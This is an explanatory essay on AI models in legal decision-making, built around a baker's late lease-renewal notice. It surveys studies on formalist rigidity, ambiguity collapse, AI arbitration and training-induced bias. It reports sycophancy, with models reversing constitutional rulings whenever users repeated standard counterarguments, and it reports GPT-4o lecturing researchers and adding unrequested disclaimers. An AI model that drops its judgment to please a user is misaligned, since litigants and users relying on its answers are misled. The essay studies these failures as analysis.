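A city that moves protesters away from a building puts other people's peace ahead of the protest, and many hard cases involve a similar choice between two things worth having. In private law, the choice is often between enforcing a clear rule and being fair to the person it hurts. Suppose a baker rents her shop under a lease that she can renew for ten years if she gives written notice by 30 June. She has put most of her savings into ovens that are too big to move. A car accident puts her in hospital in late June, and the landlord receives her notice on 3 July, which is too late under the lease. He has not promised the shop to anyone else, but rents have gone up and he would like a new tenant.

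New York's highest court decided a similar case in 1977, *J.N.A. Realty v. Cross Bay Chelsea*, in which a restaurant had carelessly missed the deadline to renew its lease. The judges held, by four votes to three, that a court can excuse the delay if the tenant would otherwise lose a substantial investment and the delay has not harmed the landlord. The dissenters read the lease the same way but thought that businesses need to be able to rely on deadlines.

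### Rule or justice

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested how language models handle this tension. Their six experiments compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models and people made about 50,000 decisions in total, each about a situation described in a short vignette. Developers have since released stronger models than any of the three.

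The human participants balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case, but the models did not. When told by Katz and Zamir to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning. When told to decide on the basis of justice, they disregarded the legal rules. A model like this would let the landlord evict the baker if asked to apply the law, but would let her stay if asked to do justice.

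A judge who weighs a rule against justice will change her decision at some point as the facts change. She might excuse a notice that is three days late but not one that is three months late, or excuse a tenant who was in hospital but not one who forgot. A model that gives justice no weight would enforce the deadline even against a tenant in intensive care whose notice came a minute late, while a model that gives the rule no weight might excuse a tenant who was a year late if her circumstances were sympathetic enough.

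The models followed their instructions, so the value judgment arguably belongs to whoever writes the prompt. That person may not realise that choosing between the words "law" and "justice" decides the outcome. But following the law doesn't always mean ignoring justice, because the law in many legal systems covers when to excuse people. Since 1977, for example, a New York court would be getting the law wrong if it enforced the baker's deadline without asking about her ovens.

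A group of people can also look more balanced than its members are. If 60 participants always enforce a deadline and 40 always excuse the tenant, the overall result looks like a compromise, even though nobody compromised. If these people were judges, they would still differ from a single model, because the tenant would have some chance of appearing before one of the 40.

A failure to notice what matters probably doesn't explain the models' rigidity. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) concludes that LLMs show some genuine conceptual competence when they apply rules. It also concludes that they may now be able to pick out a new feature of a case that people would intuitively find relevant, which critics have traditionally said AI systems cannot do. A model can recognise that the baker's accident is relevant to fairness and still give it no weight.

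*AI and the Law*, a summary of Katz's research, describes contract experiments that found a similar difference. People sometimes waived their rights, or even shared a loss, when the other party faced genuine hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as morally as well as legally right. This is a practical weakness because sharing the loss is often the most sensible way to end a dispute like the baker's, for example by letting her keep the shop but pay the higher rent.

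Telling models to balance conflicting values did not work when Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) tried it with moral dilemmas in *Human Realignment*. GPT-4 was utilitarian, choosing whatever had the best consequences overall. It essentially ignored an instruction to decide on deontological grounds, which treat some acts as wrong however much good they would do. OpenAI's later o3-mini followed that instruction faithfully but would not balance the two approaches when told to.

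Legal systems take positions on such questions. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the air force may not shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers aboard, even to save people on the ground. A utilitarian assistant would sometimes advise German officials to do what their constitution forbids. Engel and colleagues conclude that explicit instructions cannot yet fully align AI advice with the legislature's moral convictions. The difference between the two models they tested suggests that the result depends heavily on the model, so newer models need their own tests.

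### Reasons, precedents and sympathy

Courts have long used written reasons and precedent to control how judges weigh conflicting values. In theory, a judge who has to explain her decision should think more carefully and stay closer to the rules, since others will read her reasons. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, tested this theory in four experiments with people before testing models. They also looked at spillover, such as whether a precedent that departed from a rule to avoid an injustice would lead people to depart from it in an ordinary case where following it would cause no injustice.

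In the comparison of people with LLMs, being asked for reasons and being shown precedents affected the people but had little effect on the LLMs. This could partly be a ceiling effect. If a model told to follow the law already enforces nearly every deadline, neither a demand for reasons nor a precedent that enforced a deadline can make it much stricter. But a ceiling would not explain why a precedent that excused a tenant also had little effect. GPT-4o did respond to precedent in the war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran used, perhaps because no clear rule apart from the precedent covered the disputed point.

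The weak effect of writing reasons is more worrying for a court. Judges sometimes report that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they tried to justify a provisional view and couldn't. If writing reasons hardly ever changes a model's ruling, the reasons do little to test the decision, although they still give the losing party something to attack on appeal.

Two other changes to the prompt made the models somewhat less formalist, though still far more rigid than people. One was an instruction to consider sympathy for the litigants, and the other was a request to predict what judges would decide instead of deciding the case. The effect of the second prompt suggests that the models have some information about how judges depart from rules but use less of it when they decide cases themselves. If so, their rigidity comes partly from how they approach judging, and training on more legal text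 might not fix it.

Katz and Zamir also found far less "noise", their term for variation in decisions, among the models than among people. Less noise benefits litigants, since two bakers with the same lease and the same accident should not get different rulings because they had different judges. In criminal sentencing, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model it tested deviated less from the judges' average sentence than the judges did, and suggests that well-prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately.

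That measure favours any judge or model that stays near the average. Suppose five judges would give the same offender 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 months. The average is 14 months, and the judges' sentences differ from it by a mean of 2.4 months. A model that always gives 15 months is only one month away. It scores better than the judges do overall, even if the right sentence was 10 months or no prison at all. The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence and treats the average as a minimal standard. But the average includes any prejudice that the judges share, and a model that matches it closely reproduces that prejudice reliably.

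Consistency can cause harm even when rulings are fair on average. If one judge is too hard on late tenants, she affects only the tenants in her courtroom, and an appeal court can compare her rulings with other judges'. If a model used in every courtroom is too hard on them, all the rulings agree and nothing looks wrong. *AI and the Law* proposes judging AI systems on accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. A model that enforces every deadline would score perfectly on consistency but probably badly on sensitivity.

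Models are also less consistent in some disputes than Katz and Zamir's results might suggest. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) used 500 questions drawn from US cases in which the judges on the panel disagreed about who should win. The researchers changed names and other identifying facts, then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each question 20 times in identical words. They set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each word, to zero, but all three still sometimes gave different answers to the same question.

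Both studies tested GPT-4o, so the difference in their results may have more to do with the cases than with the models. When a vignette sets a rule against sympathy, anyone determined to follow the rule can reach an answer. In a case that split an appeal panel, even someone that determined may find two conflicting rules, or two readings of the same rule. A model could therefore be very consistent in the first kind of dispute and close to random in the second. A litigant who sees only one confident answer cannot tell which kind of dispute she has.

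### One answer to a divided question

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines ambiguity collapse as what happens when a model applies a single interpretation to a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the ways people normally argue about its meaning. The definition covers vague words as well as ambiguous ones. In one of the paper's examples, an Iowa school district had to comply with a state law against library books depicting "sex acts", and in 2023 it used ChatGPT to screen its books instead of having people review each one.

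People often settle on one meaning of a legal text, and judges have to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think it is different when an LLM does this, for three reasons. LLMs are cheap and always available, so one model's tendencies affect an enormous number of questions. Users may also be more inclined to treat a polished reply as the answer, whereas they would weigh a colleague's opinion. And an official interpretation, unlike an LLM's, usually has a named author, a procedure and some means of appeal. This third difference is smaller when a judge signs the ruling, because the losing party can still appeal. But a judge can reconsider the model's choice of meaning only if she knows about it.

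Suppose the judge's clerk asks a model whether a notice received on 3 July satisfies a clause requiring notice by 30 June. The model correctly says no. If the clerk records that as the answer to the case, the judge may never hear that a court could excuse the delay. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "normative smuggling" for cases in which a model's values replace the user's and the result looks neutral. Here the model could have that effect without favouring the landlord, just by answering only the narrow question.

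They also warn that an answer can become entrenched when people reuse it. If enough courts copy the same treatment of late notices into their opinions, later models will learn from those opinions, and lawyers may stop making the other argument. Legislatures sometimes leave words open on purpose. Members who disagree about which tenants deserve relief might all vote to excuse delay for "good cause" and leave the details to courts. A model that always gave the phrase one precise meaning would apply a rule that some of those members would have voted against.

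Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite Seana Shiffrin's argument that unclear law has another benefit, because some uncertainty keeps people attentive. She points to evidence that drivers slow down and have fewer accidents on streets with fewer signs and markings. The argument is less convincing for leases than for roads, because a landlord and a tenant who don't know whether a deadline counts will mostly pay lawyers to argue about it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful, and that doing so is a problem only when it causes harm.

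### Four policies for a 60–40 split

Whoever builds or buys an AI system for a court has to decide what it should do when informed people disagree. Suppose 100 experienced judges read the baker's case, and 60 would enforce the deadline while 40 would excuse her. The system could return the most common view, sample views in proportion to their support, present every reasonable view, or follow an outlook someone named in advance.

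| Policy | What happens to the baker | Tenants excused in 1,000 identical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Most common view | She loses | None |
| Sampling in proportion | She has a 40% chance of winning | About 400 |
| All reasonable views | A person decides after reading both sides | Depends on that person |
| Named outlook | Depends on the outlook | All or none, if the outlook settles the case |

An AI system that always returns the most common view among judges treats every tenant alike, but a view held by 60% of judges then decides every case. The best argument for returning the majority view assumes, with Dworkin, that the case has a correct answer. If each of the 100 judges independently had a 60% chance of finding it, the majority would be right about 97% of the time, an application of the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. But judges are not independent in this way, because they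 attend similar law schools and read the same precedents. And if Hart was right, the case may have no correct answer.

Sampling preserves the minority view, which suits researchers who want to simulate a whole bench. But it makes a litigant's outcome depend on chance. Two bakers with identical cases would get opposite rulings 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If the system let a baker ask five times, she would have a 92% chance of at least one favourable answer (1 − 0.6⁵). Random assignment of cases to human judges gives her the same odds on a first attempt. But a human judge who excuses one late tenant has taken a position that lawyers will quote back to the judge when the next tenant is late, whereas a sampled ruling creates no such commitment.

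The usual way of scoring models discourages sampling. A system that always enforces the deadline agrees with a randomly chosen judge 60% of the time. One that samples agrees only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), even though its rulings as a group look much more like the judges'. A developer who tries to maximise agreement with individual judges will therefore end up with a system that always gives the most common view. Training on human ratings also tends to narrow a model's answers.

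Presenting all reasonable views leaves the decision with a person, so it is the best of the four policies for research and drafting. Somebody still has to make value judgments about which views are reasonable enough to include and how much space each one gets. Two equally long paragraphs would make a 60–40 split look even, and the same format would be misleading if judges had split 95 to 5 on late notices. The policy is also useless for a system that has to issue the decision itself.

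A named outlook states the value judgment in writing before the dispute arises. The baker loses if the instruction is to enforce commercial deadlines strictly, and she probably wins if it is to prevent a forfeiture whenever the other side has suffered no harm. The 60–40 split does not affect the result. This seems the fairest of the four for a system that makes final decisions, because the parties can read the instruction beforehand and object to it.

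Telling a model which moral outlook to apply works only if the model follows the instruction. GPT-4 ignored the deontological instruction, and *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* cites findings that the general principles a model favours are sometimes uncorrelated with its judgments in particular cases. The outlook may also fail to settle the dispute. For example, if a tenant gives notice of renewal late and rents have gone up, it may be unclear whether the delay "harms" a landlord who has to keep him at the old rent. One could argue that the landlord loses only a windfall, since he would have had to renew if the notice had come on time. But then a late notice would hardly ever harm a landlord, and the deadline would have little effect.

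### Does a fixed method remove the choice?

Supporters of a single interpretive method hope that if every judge used it and a machine applied it, nobody's values would affect the result. Coan and Surden trace this hope back to Jeremy Bentham and the legal formalists. They find a recent version in corpus linguistics, which looks for the meaning of legal words in large collections of historical texts. The researcher still has to choose the texts and definitions, and Coan and Surden think language models also move such choices rather than remove them.

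According to the "law of conservation of judgment", if a court removes a value judgment from one part of a decision, it reappears in another. The judgment can pass between people or between stages of the decision, and it can be concentrated or spread out. When a court uses an LLM, the judgment moves to the choice of model, the wording of the question and any instruction about method.

The Third Amendment to the US Constitution bars the peacetime quartering of soldiers in a house without the owner's consent. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2024) asked ChatGPT and Claude whether it also stops a state governor from moving into someone's home. ChatGPT answered no because a governor is not a soldier, while Claude answered yes on the grounds that the amendment's purpose is to protect homes from government intrusion. Both answers are arguable, and a user who consulted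 only one model would not have known that it had chosen between the amendment's text and its purpose.

Coan and Surden's main test used questions about abortion and race in university admissions from *Dobbs* (2022) and *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023). With no instruction about method, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus both followed the Supreme Court's earlier precedents and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. The Court had done the opposite in both cases. The models reached the same results when told to decide as liberal "living constitutionalists", who think the Constitution's meaning develops over time. When told to be originalists, who follow the meaning it had when it was adopted, both models rejected the precedents and reached the opposite results.

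Coan and Surden then presented standard counterarguments, the kind they say any first-year law student could come up with. Both models reversed themselves every time. Coan and Surden attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) treats both openness to the parties' arguments and the independence to resist them as basic requirements of justice. A judge in a famous constitutional case has already heard the standard arguments, and if she changed her mind whenever someone repeated one, the outcome would depend on which lawyer spoke last.

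This was a simple simulation with two cases and two models that are now old. The models may have switched under originalism just because they applied the method correctly, since most constitutional lawyers would expect an originalist to reject both precedents. If so, the AI did not settle the abortion question without a value judgment, because the user made that judgment by choosing the method. That is less of a concern for a court that has openly adopted a method and wants to apply it. The reversals are a greater problem for such a court, because they show that naming a method did not keep the models' answers consistent.

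The law of conservation is also too strong if it means that the amount of judgment never changes. Coan and Surden admit that the comparison with physics is rough. When a legislature replaces "within a reasonable time" with "within 30 days", it makes one value judgment in public and spares courts many later ones. A supporter of machine judges can therefore agree that judgment moves and argue that it should move to the legislature.

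### A statute that answers questions

Jack Kieffaber, a recent Harvard Law School graduate, makes roughly this argument in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, which imagines a new democracy in 2030. Elected legislators write its laws, and a state-run language model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can describe what they plan to do and ask Judge.AI whether it is legal. If they go ahead and are prosecuted, its ruling matches the answer they received. The country has no lawyers, human judges or case law.

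Kieffaber asks readers to assume that Judge.AI works and then say whether the country is a utopia or a dystopia. He argues that a textualist must choose utopia. Textualists give several reasons for their method, including democracy and legitimacy, but he thinks these all reduce to predictability, and nothing could be more predictable than Judge.AI. He says the features of American government that conflict with Judge.AI, such as the separation of powers and the ban on advisory opinions, exist to limit human error and would be unnecessary. He dismisses moral objections as irrelevant to a textualist. He concludes that anyone who rejects Judge.AI is a moralist and must give a complete account of the good.

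The most attractive part of this proposal is that people could get answers in advance. A baker who could ask in May what would happen if illness delayed her notice might write it early. She would benefit even if the answer was harsh. The legislature could also read the system's answers and amend any statute whose results it disliked, before those results hurt anyone. Most people can't get such answers from American courts, and they learn what a vague law means for them only after they have acted.

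Textualists want more than predictability. A machine that ruled for whichever party's name came first in the alphabet would be perfectly predictable, but no textualist would accept it. They want rulings that are predictable because they follow the words of the law, so it matters whether those words settle the case. Kieffaber avoids this problem by stipulating that Judge.AI interprets words with perfect mathematical accuracy. But there may be no correct answer to whether a child's bicycle is a "vehicle". The machine would still have to decide, and the people who trained it would have influenced its decision.

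In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), Eric Alston and William Lehr list the kinds of cases that would cause trouble. Some are new, because social or technological change produces facts that the law was not designed for. Some are imprecise, because the legal standard does not settle how it applies to facts that everyone agrees on. Others involve values with no common measure, such as the baker's livelihood and the landlord's freedom to rely on a date. Alston and Lehr conclude that algorithms cannot replace judgment where people still dispute the underlying values. A model can produce a ruling in all of these cases, but it is harder to show the losing party why she should accept how the model weighed the values.

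A legislature can also deliberately write a standard instead of a rule. If the law tells courts to excuse a late notice when it would be "just" to do so, even a strictly textualist AI has to decide what is just. Kieffaber could reply that his legislators should write only rules, but that would be a very demanding change to legislation, since they would have to foresee the hospital, the ovens and the rising rents. His choice between moralism and formalism is false for a similar reason. Legislators who enact a tenancy law don't have a complete account of the good, but people still accept that they can decide which tenants to protect. Coan and Surden argue that even deferring to the legislature or to original meaning is a choice that needs its own justification.

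Kieffaber has since joined Kimo Gandall and Kenny McLaren, who built a private version. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025), the three accept that the United States will not hand its courts to one machine. Their product, Arbitrus.ai, instead decides private contract disputes, because federal law gives parties wide freedom to design their own arbitration. They see a contract as a small constitution whose main weakness is ambiguity, and think formalists should want a machine to resolve that ambiguity. They advertise a flat price of $10,000 instead of $100,000, and predict an "Arbitration State" in which private systems gradually displace public courts.

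The people selling Arbitrus.ai tested it on 100 hypothetical disputes and graded its opinions. They found no hallucinations or incomplete opinions, and only two ungrounded sources. These are good results for an early system, though they come from people with a stake in the product. The grading also didn't test the system's values, since a system that enforced every deadline against every tenant could still write 100 complete opinions with real sources.

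The product also does not tell parties in advance how it would rule, which was the feature that made Judge.AI attractive. Gandall and colleagues explain that federal law lets courts set aside an award if the arbitrator was evidently partial, and that nobody has settled whether giving one side an advance answer would count as partiality. They regard the system as essentially deterministic unless someone turns up the temperature, but this is worth checking because other models gave unstable answers at zero temperature. An engineer can usually make a model return the same reply to the same text, but two parties will describe their dispute in different words and could still get different answers.

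Arbitration also undermines the best reply to Coan and Surden. In Kieffaber's imaginary republic, judgment moves to elected legislators, whom tenants can vote out, but in arbitration it moves to whoever drafts the contract and selects the system. The five models in Rizner's study differed by 96 percentage points in how often they advised breaking the same contracts, so the choice of system could decide many disputes. A landlord with hundreds of shops has good reason to find out which arbitrator enforces deadlines and name it in his standard lease, while a baker signing her first lease probably won't know that the systems differ.

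## How does training carry values and bias into rulings?

A landlord can test AI arbitrators to find out which one enforces deadlines, but the test won't show which part of its training is responsible. It could be the text the developer collected, the sample answers it used, the raters it hired or the instructions it added at the end. Most companies disclose little about any of these, so researchers mainly study open models, which developers publish, sometimes along with the training text. These models are small, and hardly any of the experiments on them ask for a ruling. There is good evidence that training shapes a model's opinions, but much less about how it affects legal decisions.

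### The text a model learns from

The study most closely related to court rulings is *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, in which Shanshan Xu and colleagues compared models' views on 32 US Supreme Court cases with the models' training data. The cases came from an existing survey that asked at least 1,500 Americans about each dispute in plain language. One question was whether states could prohibit religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court had sided with the churches, and 77.4% of Republicans but only 29% of Democrats agreed with it.

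The text was far too large for anyone to read, so Xu and colleagues searched it for documents containing keywords for each case. For a case about methods of execution, these included "lethal injection", "capital punishment" and the names of the parties. Llama 3 70B then scored how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the average into a probability. They also asked eight models the survey question on each case, 30 times per model, and recorded how often each model sided with the Court. Finally, they calculated how closely each model's answers correlated with the text and with the survey across the 32 cases. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

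Two of the eight models were versions of OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. They were the only models for which the researchers could search the actual pretraining text, a collection called Dolma. For the version trained to follow instructions, the correlation between the leaning of the Dolma documents and the model's answers was 0.63, which means the documents' leaning accounts for about 40% of the variation in the answers. The correlation for an earlier version was 0.57. Neither version's answers correlated significantly with public opinion, and the same was true of most of the other models.

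This is some evidence that models get their views on legal disputes from what people write about them, which can differ a lot from what the public thinks. But GPT-4o's answers also correlated with Dolma, and OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained GPT-4o on. Large collections of web text resemble one another, so a model can match a collection that its developer never used. A correlation also doesn't show that different text would have produced different answers, because writers and models may both favour the side with better arguments.

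The measurement of the text is also rough. The number of documents per case ranged from 57 to 2,005. One document retrieved for a case about handgun bans was an article on gun sales during Barack Obama's presidency, which has little bearing on whether such bans are constitutional. Llama's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's, not far below the 0.76 between two humans. But Llama 3 70B was also one of the eight models tested, and any leaning of its own could have affected its scores.

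Xu and colleagues found no significant link between OLMo's answers and its post-training data, but this is weak evidence against a link. They found matching documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in the set of example answers, and for only 10 in the set of ratings. With ten cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed an effect as large as the one they found for pretraining. All eight models had also been through post-training, so even the effect found for pretraining reflects both stages.

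In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) could separate the stages better because the developers of OLMo 3 published intermediate versions of the model and the data for each. They had two LLMs label samples of training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents were labelled left- or right-leaning. Among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1, depending on the collection. In the example answers used for post-training, the ratio was 6.28 to 1. The true imbalance may be larger, since the labelling models missed more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones in a test on news articles.

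The researchers then compared the data's stance on eight policy issues with the models' responses to 239 statements from European voting-advice tools, and found an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already above 0.9 after pretraining and rose only to 0.96 after training on example answers. This suggests that pretraining sets the political direction and later stages mostly strengthen it. But each correlation is based on only eight issues, and the pretraining collections correlate with one another at 0.96, so the doubt about GPT-4o and Dolma applies here too.

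An overall lean to the left also does not reliably predict a lean on particular legal subjects. In the samples that Ceron and colleagues examined, distinctively left-leaning documents dealt with topics such as minority rights and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones dealt with gun laws, law enforcement and the legal side of abortion. A model could therefore learn mostly conservative arguments about guns from a collection that leans left as a whole. On law and order, both the data and the models had only a weak stance, so a left-leaning model will not necessarily be lenient with defendants.

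Only an experiment that changes the training text can show that the text causes a political lean. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports such an experiment. The researchers further trained copies of the same small model, Qwen3-8B, on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI generates with its own models. They then had each copy debate users with different political profiles and measured how often it adopted the user's position. The original model and the Wikipedia copy adopted the positions of users on the left more often. The Grokipedia copy adopted those of users on the right more often, especially the radical right. The choice of articles was enough to reverse the lean in these debates, but the experiment did not test whether it would also change the outcome of a lawsuit.

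### What judicial opinions leave out

Legal writing may also teach a model a view of judging that has little to do with left- or right-wing politics. Posner and Saran suggest that this is why the models in their war crimes experiment were more formalist than the judges. Most judges say in public that the law consists of well-defined rules and leaves them little discretion. At his confirmation hearing in 2005, John Roberts compared judges to umpires, who apply the rules and don't make them. Posner and Saran think this "official story", as they call it, is so common in the training text that it outweighs the more realistic accounts of scholars and practising lawyers, and that a model trained to continue text will decide cases the way judges say they do.

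Published opinions give a distorted picture of how judges decide. They leave out sympathy, as the judges in the experiment did when they gave their reasons, and they also omit the factual record and usually much of the parties' argument. Someone who already knows the result selects the facts, so they tend to point towards it. A model trained on thousands of opinions may learn to treat the facts of a case as leading smoothly to one answer.

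Most disputes never produce a published opinion, often because the parties settle. Suppose the baker's landlord expects the judge to pity the baker and offers her a new lease, so her case produces no opinion. Another landlord, whose tenant has no ovens and no accident to explain the delay, goes to court and wins, and his case is the one that enters a model's training data. If this happens often, deadlines will look stricter in the published cases than they are in practice, even if every judge writes honestly. Posner and Saran mention this selection problem as a reason not to study judges through published cases, but it applies equally to a model that learns from them.

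The evidence offered for this hypothesis is the policy reasons GPT-4o gave for upholding the conviction when told to rule as a realist. These reasons fit the official story, but they don't show where GPT-4o learned it. A large model's training text also includes a century of realist scholarship and plenty of journalism about lenient judges. GPT-4o evidently absorbed some of this, judging by its predictions for Fuller's fictional judges, but didn't use it in its own rulings.

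Post-training could explain that, and a footnote by Posner and Saran offers some support. When they asked GPT-4o to decide a case unethically, it lectured them and eventually complied, but only with disclaimers about the rule of law. Developers usually produce this kind of reluctance through post-training, by rewarding answers that raters find responsible. A model trained this way might treat pity for a war criminal as improper, whatever its pretraining data contained about judges.

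Posner and Saran also write that their conclusion would not apply to models that have had fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Taken literally, this would exclude the models they tested, because OpenAI, Google and Meta post-trained all of them before release. They probably meant additional training for judicial work. A more direct test would be to give the same appeal to an open model before and after post-training. If the model already ignored the defendant's remorse before post-training, the pretraining text would be the likely cause. The test would be awkward to run because a model fresh from pretraining often fails to answer the question. For now, the official story is a plausible conjecture about why models are formalist, with much better evidence for what opinions omit than for what models learn from them.

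### Learning from example answers

Post-training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model is trained on example answers. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues tracked when models' views changed during this stage. They trained four small Llama and Qwen models on one of two popular collections of examples. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, while Alpaca contains computer-generated tasks and answers. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics (for example, "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?") and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

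The models' answers shifted quickly, and the direction depended on the training examples. Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and that probability neared its peak within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca hardly changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat had this effect because its answers came from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model known for avoiding controversy. If so, the new models are cautious because of decisions OpenAI made earlier about a different product.

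The researchers next trained the models on preference ratings from UltraFeedback, a standard collection, using three different algorithms. They concluded that this stage rarely changes a model's values, which slightly overstates their own results. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 13 points, but support for action on climate change rose by 27 points under one algorithm and 20 under another. Still, their explanation for the generally small effects is convincing. In standard collections, the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same position, so the ratings carry little information about values. When the researchers built a collection in which the two answers took different positions, training on it did reshape the models' views.

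Ratings collected for a legal product could easily be of this second kind. If a developer asks lawyers to choose between a draft that enforces the baker's deadline and one that excuses her, their choice is largely a value judgment about late tenants.

### How ratings can magnify a majority

Suppose 60% of the lawyers prefer draft A, which enforces the deadline, and 40% prefer draft B, which excuses the baker. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* how standard training can turn such a split into near-unanimity.

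The developer first trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r, that should predict what raters prefer. The usual assumption is:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

With a 60–40 split, e^(r_A − r_B) must equal 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the two scores differ by ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Pursuing the score alone could make the model exploit flaws in the reward model, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. The training goal is to maximise:

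average reward − β × (divergence from the original model)

The divergence is the average of ln(p_new/p_old), where p_old and p_new are an answer's probabilities before and after training, and β sets how much change costs. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can no longer improve the total. This requires r(y) − β ln(p_new(y)/p_old(y)) to be the same for every answer y, which gives:

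p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

With two answers, the new odds on A are the old odds multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). Suppose the original model already chose A 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5, and β is 0.1. Dividing the gap by 0.1 raises 1.5 to the tenth power, so the new odds are 1.5 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 86.5 to 1, and the model now enforces the deadline 98.9% of the time. The baker's chance of a favourable answer drops from 40% to just over 1%, although four in ten lawyers sided with her.

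The table gives the result for other starting points and other values of β, with the raters always split 60–40.

| Original model chooses A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 50.0% | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| 50% of the time | 60.0% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| 60% of the time | 69.2% | 77.1% | 98.9% |

The trained model reproduces the raters' split in two of these cells, but the match is the intended kind only where β is 1 and the original model had no preference. If the original model leaned towards A, the lean and the ratings add up, even at β = 1. When β is small, the original model's lean hardly matters. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the minority view practically vanishes, preference collapse. With no penalty at all, even a 51–49 majority would win every time.

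These percentages are illustrative and don't measure any real product. They assume an exact reward model, only two possible answers, and training that continues until it yields no further gain. Developers often stop earlier, which preserves more of the original variety, although Xiao and colleagues point out that training still moves toward the same skewed target. A court may want its system to treat every late tenant alike, but in this example nobody decided that the majority's view should govern all cases. That result came from the value of β, which engineers usually choose to keep training stable.

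Xiao and colleagues reduced the effect with a different penalty, which rewards a model for keeping its answers varied. In theory, the model's answers then match the raters' proportions. In tests on two older models, the penalty narrowed the gap between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% and 41%, but the models did somewhat worse on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

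### How much amplification researchers have measured

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested directly for this kind of amplification. They selected survey questions that most Democrats answered one way and most Republicans another, and used them to build 11 training sets in which the share of Democratic answers rose from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They built sets the same way for groups defined by education and religion, then used all the sets to post-train three open models in five ways.

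On questions that the training had covered, the models usually leaned further than the data. One of the five methods was supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same objective as the formula above but needs no separate reward model. With β set to 0.1, Llama 3.1 8B's lean on the party questions exceeded the imbalance in the data by 17.9 points on average. The maximum possible was 25, because a model cannot agree with one party more than 100% of the time, so the model went more than two-thirds of the way from the mixture in its data to complete one-sidedness. Adding a round of a different reinforcement learning method cut the excess to 0.2 points, so amplification depends heavily on the training method.

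Two results are more reassuring. On questions the training had not covered, the models leaned the same way as the data, but usually less strongly. When the researchers trained the models to write out their reasoning before answering, the answers were roughly in proportion to the mixture of training examples. Many current models reason this way, so the 98.9% in the baker's case is probably too pessimistic for them. They would still side with the landlord more often as more of their training examples did.

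A developer who discovers an unwanted bias may have trouble removing it. Liu and colleagues found that a second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced examples worked well. DPO with balanced data barely changed the bias, and correcting a strong bias required data in which the opposing side had a clear majority. With some other combinations of methods, no mixture of data restored balance in the most one-sided models.

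Bias can also pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers because this is cheaper than training from scratch. Liu and colleagues had politically one-sided models answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, including one of school arithmetic problems. Smaller models trained only on these answers moved towards the political views of the models that wrote them, in every combination the researchers tried. A company that builds a legal model this way could copy a preference for landlords even if its training data contained no leases, although the experiment covered only survey opinions.

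### Balanced in conversation, one-sided in a ruling

Many chatbots respond to a political question by listing arguments for each side, which can make them seem neutral. To study how Llama 3.1 8B acquired this habit, Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the beginnings of 84 sentences to the model from before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and predicted that Medicare for All would be a disaster. Afterward, it called abortion a complex topic and listed arguments on both sides.

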